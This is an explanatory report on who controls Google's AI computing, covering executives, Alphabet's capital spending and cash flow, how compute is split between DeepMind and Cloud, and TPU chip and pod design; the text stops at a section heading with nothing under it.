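# The leaders of Google's AI computing: Pichai, Vahdat, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu

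## Who runs Google's AI computing

Google builds almost every layer of the technology behind its AI products. It designs its own chips, builds the data centers that hold them, trains its Gemini models there, and puts Gemini into Search, YouTube and the services it sells to businesses. Google is Alphabet's main company, and Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both. So a few executives in one company decide how much computing power Gemini gets.

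*Compute* is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Inference is running the finished model for users, so its cost rises with every question they ask. Google does both on its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), AI chips that it designs for its own use and now also sells. A chip can't train the next model while it is answering users, and inference is taking a growing share of Google's compute. In *Amin Vahdat (Google)* (2026), an interview with the French business site JDN, Google's infrastructure chief said that inference would soon cost more than training. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on lasting assets, here mostly servers, chips, data centers and networks.

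### Who decides what

Pichai is responsible for how much Alphabet builds and whose needs come first when chips run short. He has said that when company leaders divide computing power, they focus on giving the AI lab Google DeepMind what it needs to build cutting-edge models, according to *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg article in The Star. Anat Ashkenazi, chief financial officer of Alphabet and Google since July 2024, gives investors the capital spending forecasts and explains how the spending affects profit and cash.

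Most of the capital spending goes to the organization led by Amin Vahdat, a senior vice president and chief technologist for AI and infrastructure. *Amin Vahdat*, Google's official biography of him, lists his team's work as custom chips, data centers, the network, and supply chain and operations.

Thomas Kurian is chief executive of Google Cloud, which sells computing capacity to outside customers and so competes with Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, for the same TPUs. Koray Kavukcuoglu leads Google DeepMind as senior vice president and oversees Gemini's development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams.

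Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and ran it until August 5, 2026. He is now its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and he still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. He advises Kavukcuoglu and works with Pichai on strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. An Alphabet spokesperson told Reuters that Hassabis would have few direct reports (Cai, *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*, August 5, 2026).

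### The 2023 merger

For nine years Google had two AI labs. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and kept running it from London after Google bought it in 2014 for around $650 million. Jeff Dean co-founded the other lab, Google Brain, in the United States in 2011. He was already revered inside Google for the infrastructure he had built with his colleague Sanjay Ghemawat. DeepMind had top-down management, while Brain's researchers chose their own projects with little supervision.

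The success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in late 2022, ended the arrangement. In April 2023 Pichai and Hassabis announced in *Google DeepMind* that the labs would merge. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit. Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai. He was to lead the most important technical projects, starting with a series of large multimodal models. Pichai called this an "elevated role". Two people familiar with the matter told Fortune (2023) that it took Dean out of management.

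Hassabis has since given a shortage of compute as one reason for the merger. Google "didn't have enough compute to have two, you know, frontier projects", he said in a February 2026 interview reported in Lichtenberg (2026), *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*. If a model's quality depends heavily on how much compute goes into it, two labs with half the chips each will probably both lose to a competitor who puts everything into one model. Hassabis's 2023 note to staff, in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, listed computing power among the things the new unit would bring together, but didn't mention a shortage. His February remark is a recollection from almost three years later, though nothing in the note contradicts it.

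After the merger, Kavukcuoglu led a large part of the research organization. Zoubin Ghahramani, who was joining the research leadership, reported to him. Hassabis also put Kavukcuoglu in charge of a new scientific board that would oversee the unit's research.

In the same week, Google moved the engineers who design its AI chips into Kurian's Google Cloud division, according to Gardizy and Efrati in The Information. They saw the move as a way to make Cloud more competitive with Microsoft and Amazon. By the end of April 2023, one lab was building Google's frontier models, and the engineers who designed its chips worked in Cloud, which sold computing to customers.

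### Vahdat's career and promotion

Vahdat comes from academic research on computer networks. He was a research intern at Xerox PARC in the early 1990s, earned a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley, and became a professor at the University of California, San Diego. Much of his research dealt with connecting many computers so they work together as one machine. Google needed to do this because no single computer could serve its users or hold its data.

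Google hired Vahdat in 2010 to work on optical circuit switching, which redirects light between fibers so that software can rewire a network. He led Google's networking organization until 2019, then became general manager of the hardware and software for networking, compute and storage. According to Albergotti (2025), in *Google names new chief of AI infrastructure buildout*, two senior Google engineers, Luiz Barroso and Urs Hölzle, mentored him in management. Vahdat's team rebuilt Jupiter, the network that connects everything inside a Google data center, and he has overseen Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines across the company. The National Academy of Engineering elected him in 2023 for his work on networks.

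Both systems were in place well before the AI boom and became very important to it. Training a frontier model means passing huge amounts of data between processors, so a slow network leaves expensive chips waiting. A poor scheduler also leaves them idle. Someone who had spent a decade on these two problems was an obvious candidate to run an AI buildout.

In December 2025 Google made Vahdat chief technologist for AI infrastructure. Albergotti, who saw the internal memo, reported that Vahdat became one of 15 to 20 people who report directly to Pichai. In the memo, Kurian told staff that the change "establishes AI Infrastructure as a key focus area for the company". Albergotti doesn't say who Vahdat reported to before, but the fact that Kurian announced the change suggests it was Kurian. That would fit with the transfer of the chip engineers to Cloud in 2023. Kurian also reports to Pichai, and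 his division sells part of the computing capacity that Vahdat builds.

### Kavukcuoglu's rise and the changes of August 2026

Kavukcuoglu had started to become more independent of Hassabis six months before Vahdat's promotion. He was born in Turkey, studied at New York University under the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, and has been at DeepMind for 13 years. There he started the deep learning team and led the work on DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games, and on WaveNet, which generates speech. In June 2025 Pichai gave him a second job as Google's chief AI architect, a senior vice president reporting directly to Pichai, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development*. His task was to get Gemini into Google's products faster. He stayed on as DeepMind's chief technology officer, so for about a year he reported to both Pichai and Hassabis. He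 also moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California.

On August 5, 2026, Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would stop running the lab day to day and that Kavukcuoglu would lead it, reporting to Pichai. Nobody took over the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that some employees saw this as a loss of standing for the lab, because a senior vice president had replaced a CEO. Kavukcuoglu had held that rank since 2025, however. On paper, his job changed in that he now led the whole lab and had one boss instead of two.

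Dean's departure became public on the same day. He left with Ghemawat and two other prominent researchers, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Google is an investor and will supply the company with cloud computing. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Dean told the New York Times that outside a public company the team could make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. A Google spokesperson said Dean's exit and Hassabis's move were unconnected.

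Dean's exit probably affects the control of compute less than his fame suggests. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* that Dean had few direct reports and didn't run a major division. Researchers under the departing leaders had more to lose. Cai found in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* that some of them had enjoyed unusual freedom to work on things other than Gemini, and that Google didn't immediately tell them what would happen to their projects.

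Reports give two different accounts of why Hassabis stepped back, and both could easily be true. Two people familiar with his thinking told Albergotti that nobody pushed him out and that he had found little satisfaction in being a technology executive. OODA Loop's *Google's AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind's Hassabis steps aside* summarized a Financial Times report that executives had become frustrated with him.

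### Did power move to California?

Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune that the reorganization shifted power from London to Mountain View and that, without its own CEO, the lab was losing some of its independence. One of them called it only a "small step" in a longer trend. Google disputed this. Its spokesperson said that Hassabis and much of the lab's leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and its research autonomy. Nolan (2026) reports both sides in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*.

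Martin Peers took a much calmer view in The Information, writing that the news "doesn't mean much". He argued that Hassabis was the lab's public face and visionary scientist, while Kavukcuoglu already ran it day to day.

Other reporters' sources support Peers on that last point. Albergotti's sources said that Hassabis had been handing over Gemini and consumer AI for at least a year. Five people told Cai that Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing model development for more than a year, and two said that Hassabis began handing management of Gemini to his deputies soon after the project began in 2023. These reporters may have talked to some of the same people, but no one seems to have told any of them otherwise.

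The engineers may still have been right. If Kavukcuoglu was already in charge of Gemini when he moved to California in 2025, control of Gemini moved with him, and the August announcement made official a shift that had mostly happened. One of Nolan's engineers said the company had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while.

Some things did change in August. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff at a meeting the next day that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind to Google's corporate structure, according to two of Cai's sources. A Google spokesperson told Cai that Kavukcuoglu would have final say on major decisions for the lab. Google's assurance about London is accurate about offices and staff, but Kavukcuoglu works in Mountain View.

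For compute, the most concrete effect of Kavukcuoglu's appointment may be on relations with Google Cloud. The lab and Cloud had been at odds over how to allocate scarce TPUs, and senior Cloud leaders expected the appointment to ease the tension, one source told Cai. Kavukcuoglu had been the lab's main contact with Cloud even before he left London, and he had a reputation for being more interested in commercial products than Hassabis was. The source didn't say whether the appointment would mean more TPUs for Gemini or more for Cloud's customers.

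### Documented lines and informal influence

Kavukcuoglu and Vahdat both report to Pichai. The firmest evidence is, for Kavukcuoglu, Pichai's own memo and, for Vahdat, the internal memo that Albergotti saw. So when Google DeepMind and Google Cloud can't agree over chips, Pichai seems to be the first executive with authority over both of them and over the supplier. This is inferred from the organization chart, and Google hasn't described how it settles such disputes.

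The chart also leaves out Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, who no longer has an executive title. A single anonymous source told Cai that Brin had used his implicit power as a founder to push resources toward particular areas, including recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself without human intervention. Google declined to answer questions about Brin's recent involvement. Hassabis gave the claim some support on the record, telling Fortune in February 2026 that Brin had been "in the weeds, programming". Lichtenberg, writing about that interview, credited the founders' return with helping to secure the resources for training large models. According to the Financial Times, Kavukcuoglu now works at a desk beside Brin's.

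No public source appears to identify the person who manages compute inside Google DeepMind. Pichai and Hassabis didn't mention such a post in their August memos. When Bloomberg asked about compute allocation, Google replied that it had a "rigorous, ongoing process" and didn't say who ran it. Anna Goldie, a former DeepMind researcher who left to found a startup, told Bloomberg that she no longer has to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission", which suggests that the decisions are made well above individual research teams. Kavukcuoglu presumably approves the largest allocations within the lab, since he has the final say on its major decisions, but Google hasn't said whether that includes compute.

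## How Alphabet pays for computing capacity and divides it

Pichai can only divide computing power that Alphabet has already paid for, and the company commits the money well before the chips are running. In February 2026, Ashkenazi explained how Alphabet decides what to spend, in the *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). The company estimates what each investment could return in the short and long term, sets a company-wide total, and then divides it among its businesses. It also checks the total against its cash flow and balance sheet. Alphabet gives investors the total as capex guidance, a forecast for the year that executives update on quarterly calls.

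### Forecasts and results

Alphabet's early spending forecasts have been too low. The company spent $52.5 billion in 2024 and at first expected to spend $75 billion in 2025. It raised that forecast to $85 billion in July 2025, according to PYMNTS's article *Pichai*, and to $91–93 billion in October, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). It ended up spending $91.4 billion, 22% more than it first forecast.

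| Year | Forecast made in | Forecast | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | | | $52.5 billion |
| 2025 | Early 2025 | $75 billion | |
| | July 2025 | $85 billion | |
| | October 2025 | $91–93 billion | $91.4 billion |
| 2026 | February 2026 | $175–185 billion | |
| | April 2026 | $180–190 billion | |
| | July 2026 | $195–205 billion | |
| | October 2026 | $195–205 billion | $132.0 billion by the end of September |

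The two increases in 2026 had different causes. In April, Ashkenazi raised both ends of the range by $5 billion to cover investment related to Intersect, a data center and energy company that Alphabet had just bought (Alphabet, *2026 Q1 Earnings Call*, 2026). The July increase was three times as large. Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of that month's call with a summary in Chinese, attributes it to faster growth in demand for AI.

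Alphabet spent $35.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $44.9 billion in the second and $51.4 billion in the third, a total of $132.0 billion. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) puts the remaining fourth-quarter spending at $63–73 billion. That would bring the year's total to $195–205 billion, the range SiliconANGLE (2026) reported from the July call.

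Alphabet has to spend 23% more in the fourth quarter than in the third, itself a record, to reach the bottom of that range, and 42% more to reach the top. Ashkenazi said in February that spending would climb during the year. She also warned that the supply of parts, their prices and the timing of payments could move the reported figure. If Alphabet ends the year a few billion dollars short, late deliveries would be a more likely reason than a change of plan.

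### From spending to working capacity

About 60% of Alphabet's investment in technical infrastructure buys servers, the machines that hold the chips. The other 40% goes to data centers and networking equipment. Ashkenazi gave this split for 2025 and expected 2026 to be similar. If nearly all of a $200 billion budget goes to infrastructure, Alphabet would spend somewhat less than $120 billion on servers and somewhat less than $80 billion on data centers and networking equipment.

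The split between servers and buildings affects profit because companies spread the cost of an asset over the years they expect to use it, as depreciation. That can be 40 years or longer for a building, but it is much shorter for servers, which wear out or become obsolete sooner. Alphabet's depreciation rose 38% in 2025, from $15.3 billion to $21.1 billion. Most of the 2026 spending has yet to show up in depreciation, so it reduces cash flow before it reduces profit.

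New capacity also takes time to arrive. When an analyst asked in February how Google would close the gap between supply and demand, Pichai said that this year's capacity depended on what the company had done in earlier years, and that parts of the supply chain were getting slower. He expected Google to be short of supply all year, even with a budget about twice the last one. When asked what kept him up at night, he named compute capacity first and listed power, land and the supply chain as the constraints.

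Doubling spending does not double computing power if prices rise, and some of Alphabet's extra spending probably buys the same equipment at higher prices. In April an analyst asked whether the spending forecasts for 2026 and 2027 allowed for rising prices in the supply chain. Pichai said that Alphabet was "factoring that into any commentary we give", but did not say how much of the increase came from higher prices.

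Pichai said in February that Google had cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% over 2025 by improving its models and using its machines more fully. At the lower cost, the same money serves about four and a half times as many requests. But demand also grew. Google measures it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Customers using Google's models directly through its programming interface processed 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025. By July 2026 they were processing about 22 billion a minute, and Pichai said that Google was still short of supply.

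Google is renting data center capacity as a stopgap. In February Ashkenazi said that the company mostly built its own data centers and leased from others "on occasion". By July it needed to lease more. She told investors that Alphabet would lease capacity from third parties in the third quarter, which would slightly reduce Cloud's profit margin, according to Rivkin's *Alphabet Inc (GOOG:NASDAQ)*, an investment firm's note. According to Statementdog's summary of the call, the rented capacity lets Google serve large customers until its own data centers are ready. One example is SpaceX, in which Alphabet owns a stake. Management accepted the high short-term cost because it expected a good return over time.

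### Who gets the capacity

In April the analyst Michael Nathanson asked Pichai directly how he chose between internal and external projects when there wasn't enough for both. Pichai joked that he looked forward to Gemini helping him with the question. Then he said that the starting point was what Google needed to develop and train frontier models:

> "the compute needed for GDM, because it's a foundation for everything we do."

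Google puts Google DeepMind's computing needs first, which Pichai called "a core principle with which we operate". Long-range plans for Google Cloud and for Search, YouTube and other core products come next. Pichai said Google compares these uses by return on invested capital, the profit it expects for each dollar it puts in.

Statementdog's summary of the July call gives the same order in slightly different terms, with the lab's work on frontier AGI first, followed by Search, YouTube and Cloud. Pichai didn't mention AGI in his April answer, but the July wording is a summarizer's paraphrase, so it isn't good evidence of a new policy.

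Although DeepMind's needs come first, Ashkenazi said in February that just over half of Google's machine learning compute in 2026 would go to the Cloud business. That leaves a little less than half for DeepMind's research, Search, YouTube, the Gemini app and Alphabet's smaller companies. Both statements can be true if Google first sets aside what DeepMind needs and then gives Cloud most of the remainder. Some of Cloud's share also runs Gemini, because Cloud sells access to DeepMind's models as well as to bare chips.

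The principle leaves open how much computing capacity DeepMind needs. A lab that trains frontier models can nearly always use more chips, so somebody has to decide when it has enough. Google hasn't published a figure or a test for that.

The February split may be out of date as well. Cloud's backlog, the value of signed contracts that Google hasn't yet counted as revenue, rose from $240 billion at the end of 2025 to $462 billion at the end of March. When an analyst asked in April for an update on how much capacity went to internal and external users, Pichai talked about long-range planning but didn't give a new number.

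Cloud seems to be losing sales to the shortage. Pichai said on the April call that the division would have brought in more revenue if Google had had enough capacity for its customers. This is the clearest public evidence that the priority rule costs Google revenue. It is hard to tell whether the rule is worth that cost, because the return on a better model is much harder to measure than the price of a cloud contract.

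### TPU systems in other companies' data centers

Until 2026, outside customers rented TPUs in Google's cloud. In April Pichai announced that Google would also deliver them to select customers for use in their own data centers. He said that trading firms and some frontier AI labs had asked for this, and that larger volumes would lower the cost of Google's own computing too.

Kurian joined the October call to explain the business, as Haranas (2026) reported in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. Kurian said customers buy a TPU system, which includes the chips, optical networking, compilers that translate programs for the hardware, and other software. He said Google is also supplying systems through other providers, including Oracle and the infrastructure company Crux AI.

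Kurian said that Google had more than 100 significant TPU customers, but the report of his remarks doesn't name the largest. In April Pichai had named the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, the trading firm Hudson River Trading and the robot maker Boston Dynamics. Anthropic, which competes with Google DeepMind, said in October 2025 that it planned to use up to one million TPUs. When an analyst asked about profit margins on "$100 billion deals" with AI companies, Pichai declined to discuss specific contracts.

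Google can give a rented TPU to another user when the contract ends, but it can't reassign one it has sold. However, a system in a customer's building doesn't use Google's land or power, and Google can count the revenue when it ships the hardware. Selling some systems may take little capacity from DeepMind if buildings are scarcer than chips, but if chips are scarcer, each one sold is one that Gemini can't use. Executives have described both shortages without saying which is worse.

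The sales are still fairly new. Ashkenazi said in April that Google would record only a small percentage of the revenue from these agreements in 2026 and the vast majority in 2027. She said the amounts would vary widely between quarters, depending on shipments. By October, TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to Cloud's growth, though Kurian said that Google Cloud Platform, the main rental business, still brought in the vast majority of revenue.

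### The investors' objection

For years Alphabet paid for its data centers with cash from its businesses and had plenty left over. Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital spending, was $73.3 billion in 2025 but turned negative in the second quarter of 2026.

| Quarter | Cash from operations | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $52.4 billion | $27.9 billion | $24.6 billion |
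| Q1 2026 | $45.8 billion | $35.7 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $39.0 billion | $44.9 billion | −$5.9 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |

(The second-quarter figure for cash from operations follows from the other two.)

Over the first three quarters of 2026, the shortfall was $4.9 billion, which is small for a company of Alphabet's size. It will probably be larger in the fourth quarter. Even if operations bring in $52.4 billion, as they did a year earlier, capex of $63–73 billion would leave Alphabet about $11–21 billion short.

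Alphabet has raised far more outside money than the shortfall. In June it announced $84.8 billion in new equity, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, according to Gerut's *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026). It raised $49.6 billion from common and preferred stock in the second quarter, according to Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). In the third quarter, it sold another $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, Rijo reported. In the last quarter of 2025, by contrast, Alphabet bought back $5.5 billion of its own shares.

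Alphabet held $242.5 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June, almost twice as much as in March, but it is also taking on long-term obligations. Its long-term debt rose about 479% in a year, according to *Alphabet财报* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng). *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's third-quarter filing listed $1.08 trillion of commitments extending past 2031, more than five times its capex for 2026. Such commitments make it harder to cut back if demand for AI is weaker than expected.

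Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading on October 28, when it published its third-quarter results. The next day they fell nearly 13%, which took more than $500 billion off the company's value, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026). Luke Lango, an independent analyst quoted by Gerut, wrote that Alphabet was now paying for the buildout "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash". He thought investors were punishing the company for that, but that the problem was financing, not demand.

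Capex can't be the whole explanation, because it came in below forecasts. Analysts had expected $55.1 billion of capex and free cash flow of about −$2.7 billion, according to 凤凰网. Those estimates imply about $52 billion of cash from operations, some $10 billion more than Alphabet reported. The gap is approximate, since the estimates may come from different groups of analysts, but the surprise seems to have been in operating cash. Search revenue grew 12% when analysts expected 15%, and David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors wrote that Cloud had done its job and that the problem was "everything else". Search has long paid for Google's research, so weaker growth there makes the same capex harder to fund.

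### Management's reply

Alphabet's executives answer that customers want more computing than Google can supply, and that the investment is already earning money. Their best evidence is the growth of Cloud, whose revenue rose 48% in the last quarter of 2025, then 63%, 82% and 103% in the next three, reaching $30.7 billion. Cloud's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was $11.1 billion, about three times as much as a year earlier. Its operating margin rose from 35.6% in the second quarter to 36.2% in the third, even though management had expected rented capacity and TPU sales to lower it.

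This is strong evidence that the capacity already running is profitable, but weaker evidence that the capacity Alphabet is buying now will be, because most of the depreciation on that equipment is still to come. TPU system sales also raise the growth rate a little. Kurian said that growth without them was "very, very strong", but Haranas reported no figure.

The backlog supports management's case less than its size suggests. It stood at $514 billion in July, and Alphabet expected to turn just over half of it into revenue within 24 months, or around $130 billion a year. Cloud's third-quarter revenue was already equivalent to $123 billion a year, so the signed contracts are enough to keep revenue near its present level for roughly two years. Further growth has to come from new contracts and from customers who use more than they committed to. Pichai said in July that existing customers were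 exceeding their commitments by more than 50%.

### Spending in 2027

Alphabet says it expects to spend much more in 2027 but has not said how much. In April Ashkenazi said that she expected capex to "significantly increase compared to 2026". Executives repeated this in July, after raising the 2026 forecast. In October Ashkenazi again gave no details, saying that they would come with the fourth-quarter results.

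Gerut gives a spending figure of $300 billion without naming a source. 凤凰网 presents spending above $300 billion as the company's expectation, which is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's decision to withhold the details. Until Alphabet publishes a range, it is safer to treat the number as an outside estimate. Spending that much would be an increase of about half over 2026. Judging by the third quarter, Alphabet would need either much more cash from its operations or another large round of borrowing and share sales to pay for it.

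## How Vahdat's organization builds TPU systems

Vahdat's organization designs TPUs, connects thousands of them into pods that can each work on a single job, and plans data centers around them. It also buys Nvidia's chips. At an event in April 2026, Vahdat stressed that Google was among the first customers for Nvidia's Vera Rubin servers, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*.

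### How a TPU multiplies matrices

Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each number in the result is a sum of many products. A conventional processor repeatedly fetches numbers from memory and writes partial results back, which can take more time and energy than the arithmetic. TPUs avoid most of these reads and writes by using a *systolic array*, a grid of small cells that pass numbers directly to their neighbors.

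*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explains how the grid works. The chip loads the model's weights into the grid, one per cell, and leaves them there. The inputs enter from the edge and move from cell to cell. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the product to the total from the previous cell, and passes the new total on. For example, if two cells have weights 2 and 4 and receive inputs 3 and 5, the first passes on 3 × 2 = 6, and the second adds 5 × 4 = 20 to get 26. The chip sends only the finished result to memory.

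Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, has arrays 256 cells wide and 256 deep, so each can do 65,536 of these steps per clock cycle. An array only reaches that rate with matrices that fill it. The attention layers in Meta's Llama 3 8B, which relate the words of a text to one another, use matrices with one side only 128 numbers long. These fill at most half the array, and the other half multiplies by zero. In OpenAI's gpt-oss, that side is 64 numbers long, so the matrices fill at most a quarter. Nvidia's chips work in smaller blocks and waste much less of their capacity. Having the Gemini team and the chip designers in one company is an advantage because a lab that knows the chip's dimensions can choose a model that fits it.

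Vahdat's team plans TPUs with Google DeepMind years ahead, a process he described in an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, reported by 张 in *谷歌AI基建主管谈*. Google has five or six TPU generations under way at once, from early concepts to chips in production. For a chip still in design, the two groups forecast what models will look like three or four years later. If DeepMind finds a large enough improvement just before a design goes to the factory, they will consider delaying the chip to include it. Vahdat said he talked to Kavukcuoglu and Hassabis several times a week.

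### From the first TPU to the Ironwood pod

Google first designed TPUs for its own services, including voice recognition and translation, as Vahdat wrote in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026). Norman Jouppi and colleagues described the first TPU in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017). The chip had been in Google's data centers since 2015 and could only run trained models. The second generation could also train models, which required connecting many chips.

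The second and third generations connected each chip to four neighbors in a flat grid, and the fourth connected each chip to six in a three-dimensional grid. In both, the ends of each row join to form a ring, which makes the grid a *torus* and halves the longest trip along a row. Jouppi and colleagues described the fourth-generation pod in a second paper, in 2023. The pod had 4,096 chips, connected by optical circuit switches that made up less than 5% of the system's cost.

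Ironwood keeps the three-dimensional torus. Each rack holds 64 chips in a cube of 4 × 4 × 4, and optical circuit switches join 144 cubes into a full pod of 9,216 chips. Each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory and a peak speed of 4.6 petaflops, or 4.6 million billion operations a second, according to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*. That speed is for FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits. Google Cloud's official product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, lists 42.5 exaflops for the full pod.

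The Next Web calls this more than 24 times the capacity of El Capitan, then the world's most powerful supercomputer. The comparison isn't very meaningful, because El Capitan's rating is for 64-bit arithmetic, which is much more demanding.

### Failures and goodput

The system would reach 42.5 exaflops only if every part of every chip were busy all the time, and no real job comes close. Some of the array is empty, chips wait for data, and parts break. With 100,000 accelerators, Vahdat told Sequoia, something is always broken. He said he therefore judges his team by *goodput*, the useful work a system completes under real conditions, including failures.

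A single failure can waste a lot of computing time because the chips in a large job work in step, and if one stops, the others soon have to stop too. The software therefore periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the job's state. After a failure, it loads the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since then. The chips are busy during this time, but the repeated work doesn't count as goodput because it only brings the job back to where it was.

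This gets harder as a job uses more chips, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each chip fails once in five years on average. A job using a full Ironwood pod would have about five failures a day. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, each failure would lose 15 minutes of work on average. If restarting takes another 10 minutes, the job would lose about two hours a day, and goodput would be a little over 90%. With the same checkpoints and restarts, a job on 100,000 chips would have about 55 failures a day and lose nearly 23 hours out of 24. A job that size needs much more frequent checkpoints and much faster recovery.

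Optical circuit switches speed up the recovery. Google's first ones used tiny mirrors that tilt to send light from any incoming fiber to any outgoing one. If a job runs on racks A, B and C, and B fails, software tilts the mirrors so that the fibers that led to B now lead to a spare rack, D. This restores the torus without anyone moving a cable, and the job can restart from its checkpoint. Vahdat said the redirection takes milliseconds, while Ibarra and colleagues wrote that Google can rewire around a failure in seconds. Vahdat may have meant only the switching itself.

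The switches can't recover the work done since the last checkpoint, and a spare rack doesn't fix a software bug. Vahdat said that compilers and operating systems also cause failures, that no single cause dominates, and that every new generation of hardware brings new causes.

### The data center around the pod

Google used to design data centers as general-purpose buildings to last 25 to 30 years and hold many generations of hardware. Vahdat said the company now often designs a building for the specific machines it will hold. A storage rack draws 10 to 40 kilowatts and an AI rack draws hundreds, so a building that suits both wastes a lot of space or power equipment. The specialized buildings are less flexible, because if Google later wants TPUs in one designed for disks, much of the floor will stay empty.

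AI agents make the planning harder. An agent sends requests much faster than a person, who pauses to read and think between them. It also needs ordinary processors to interpret each answer, fetch files and choose the next step. Putting those processors next to the TPUs makes the building less specialized, but putting them in another building adds hundreds of microseconds to each exchange.

Vahdat told Latitude Media in spring 2026 that a training site will probably switch to serving users after a year or two, because whoever trains the models will then want the newest chips. DeepMind's priority for new chips therefore takes less capacity from the rest of Google than it seems to, since much of that capacity later becomes available for inference.

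### Why the eighth generation has separate chips

That arrangement works best if one chip is good at both jobs, as Ironwood is meant to be. In April 2026, however, Google announced two chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. Vahdat told Sequoia that a single chip was a compromise for both kinds of work, and that inference was on its way to half of all computing or more. At that scale, the gain from specializing was worth some loss of flexibility. Each chip can still do the other's work, though less efficiently, so Google doesn't have to predict demand for both over the hardware's six-year life.

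Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, give the specifications of the new chips:

| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Both | Training | Inference |
| Peak speed per chip | 4.6 petaflops (8-bit) | 12.6 petaflops (4-bit) | 10.1 petaflops (4-bit) |
| Memory | 192 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 7.4 TB/s | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| Largest pod | 9,216 chips | 9,600 chips | 1,152 chips |

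The table gives 8t's speed in 4-bit arithmetic and Ironwood's in 8-bit. Google Cloud compares across these formats when it advertises nearly three times as much computing per pod for 8t as for Ironwood (9,600 × 12.6 petaflops is 2.8 times 42.5 exaflops). Gupta and Mugazambi write that the 4-bit format doubles the speed of the matrix unit, so in 8-bit arithmetic an 8t pod would be only about 1.4 times as fast as an Ironwood pod. How much of the larger gain a lab gets depends on how much of its training can use 4-bit numbers without harming the model.

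The 8i has more memory and more bandwidth because a model usually writes one token at a time. For each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and the arithmetic units are often idle while it does. The 8i also has three times as much fast memory on the chip as Ironwood, so it can keep more of a long conversation there.

The 8i also has a different network, called Boardfly. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few of many smaller neural networks on different chips. In a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, the longest trip goes halfway around each ring, which takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps. Boardfly cuts this to seven by adding more direct links between groups of chips. Vahdat said the older design "didn't support latency, it supported throughput", according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference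 leaps* (2026). That suited training, where total output matters most, but delays matter more when a user is waiting for an answer.

In November 2026 Google added two more systems based on the same chips. TPU 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package and fits twice as much silicon into a rack. It is for large models and very long inputs, where memory is the bottleneck (Dotson, 2026, *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*). TPU 8tx is for governments and regulated companies with sensitive data. Companies normally encrypt data in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt the data to process it. The 8tx does this inside a protected area of the hardware.

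Although 8tx is mainly for inference, it combines the 8t training chip with AMD processors and the Boardfly network, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. Google could reuse the chip because it hadn't designed 8t only for training. Google hadn't yet published full specifications, prices or shipping dates for either new system, and its product page listed all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon".

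Google may specialize its chips further. SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly developing ‘Frozen v2’ AI chip optimized for Gemini models* (2026), citing The Information, describes a chip planned for 2028 with six to ten times the performance per watt of current ones. The more closely a chip fits one version of Gemini, the more Google loses if DeepMind changes the model's design.

### SemiAnalysis's test of Ironwood

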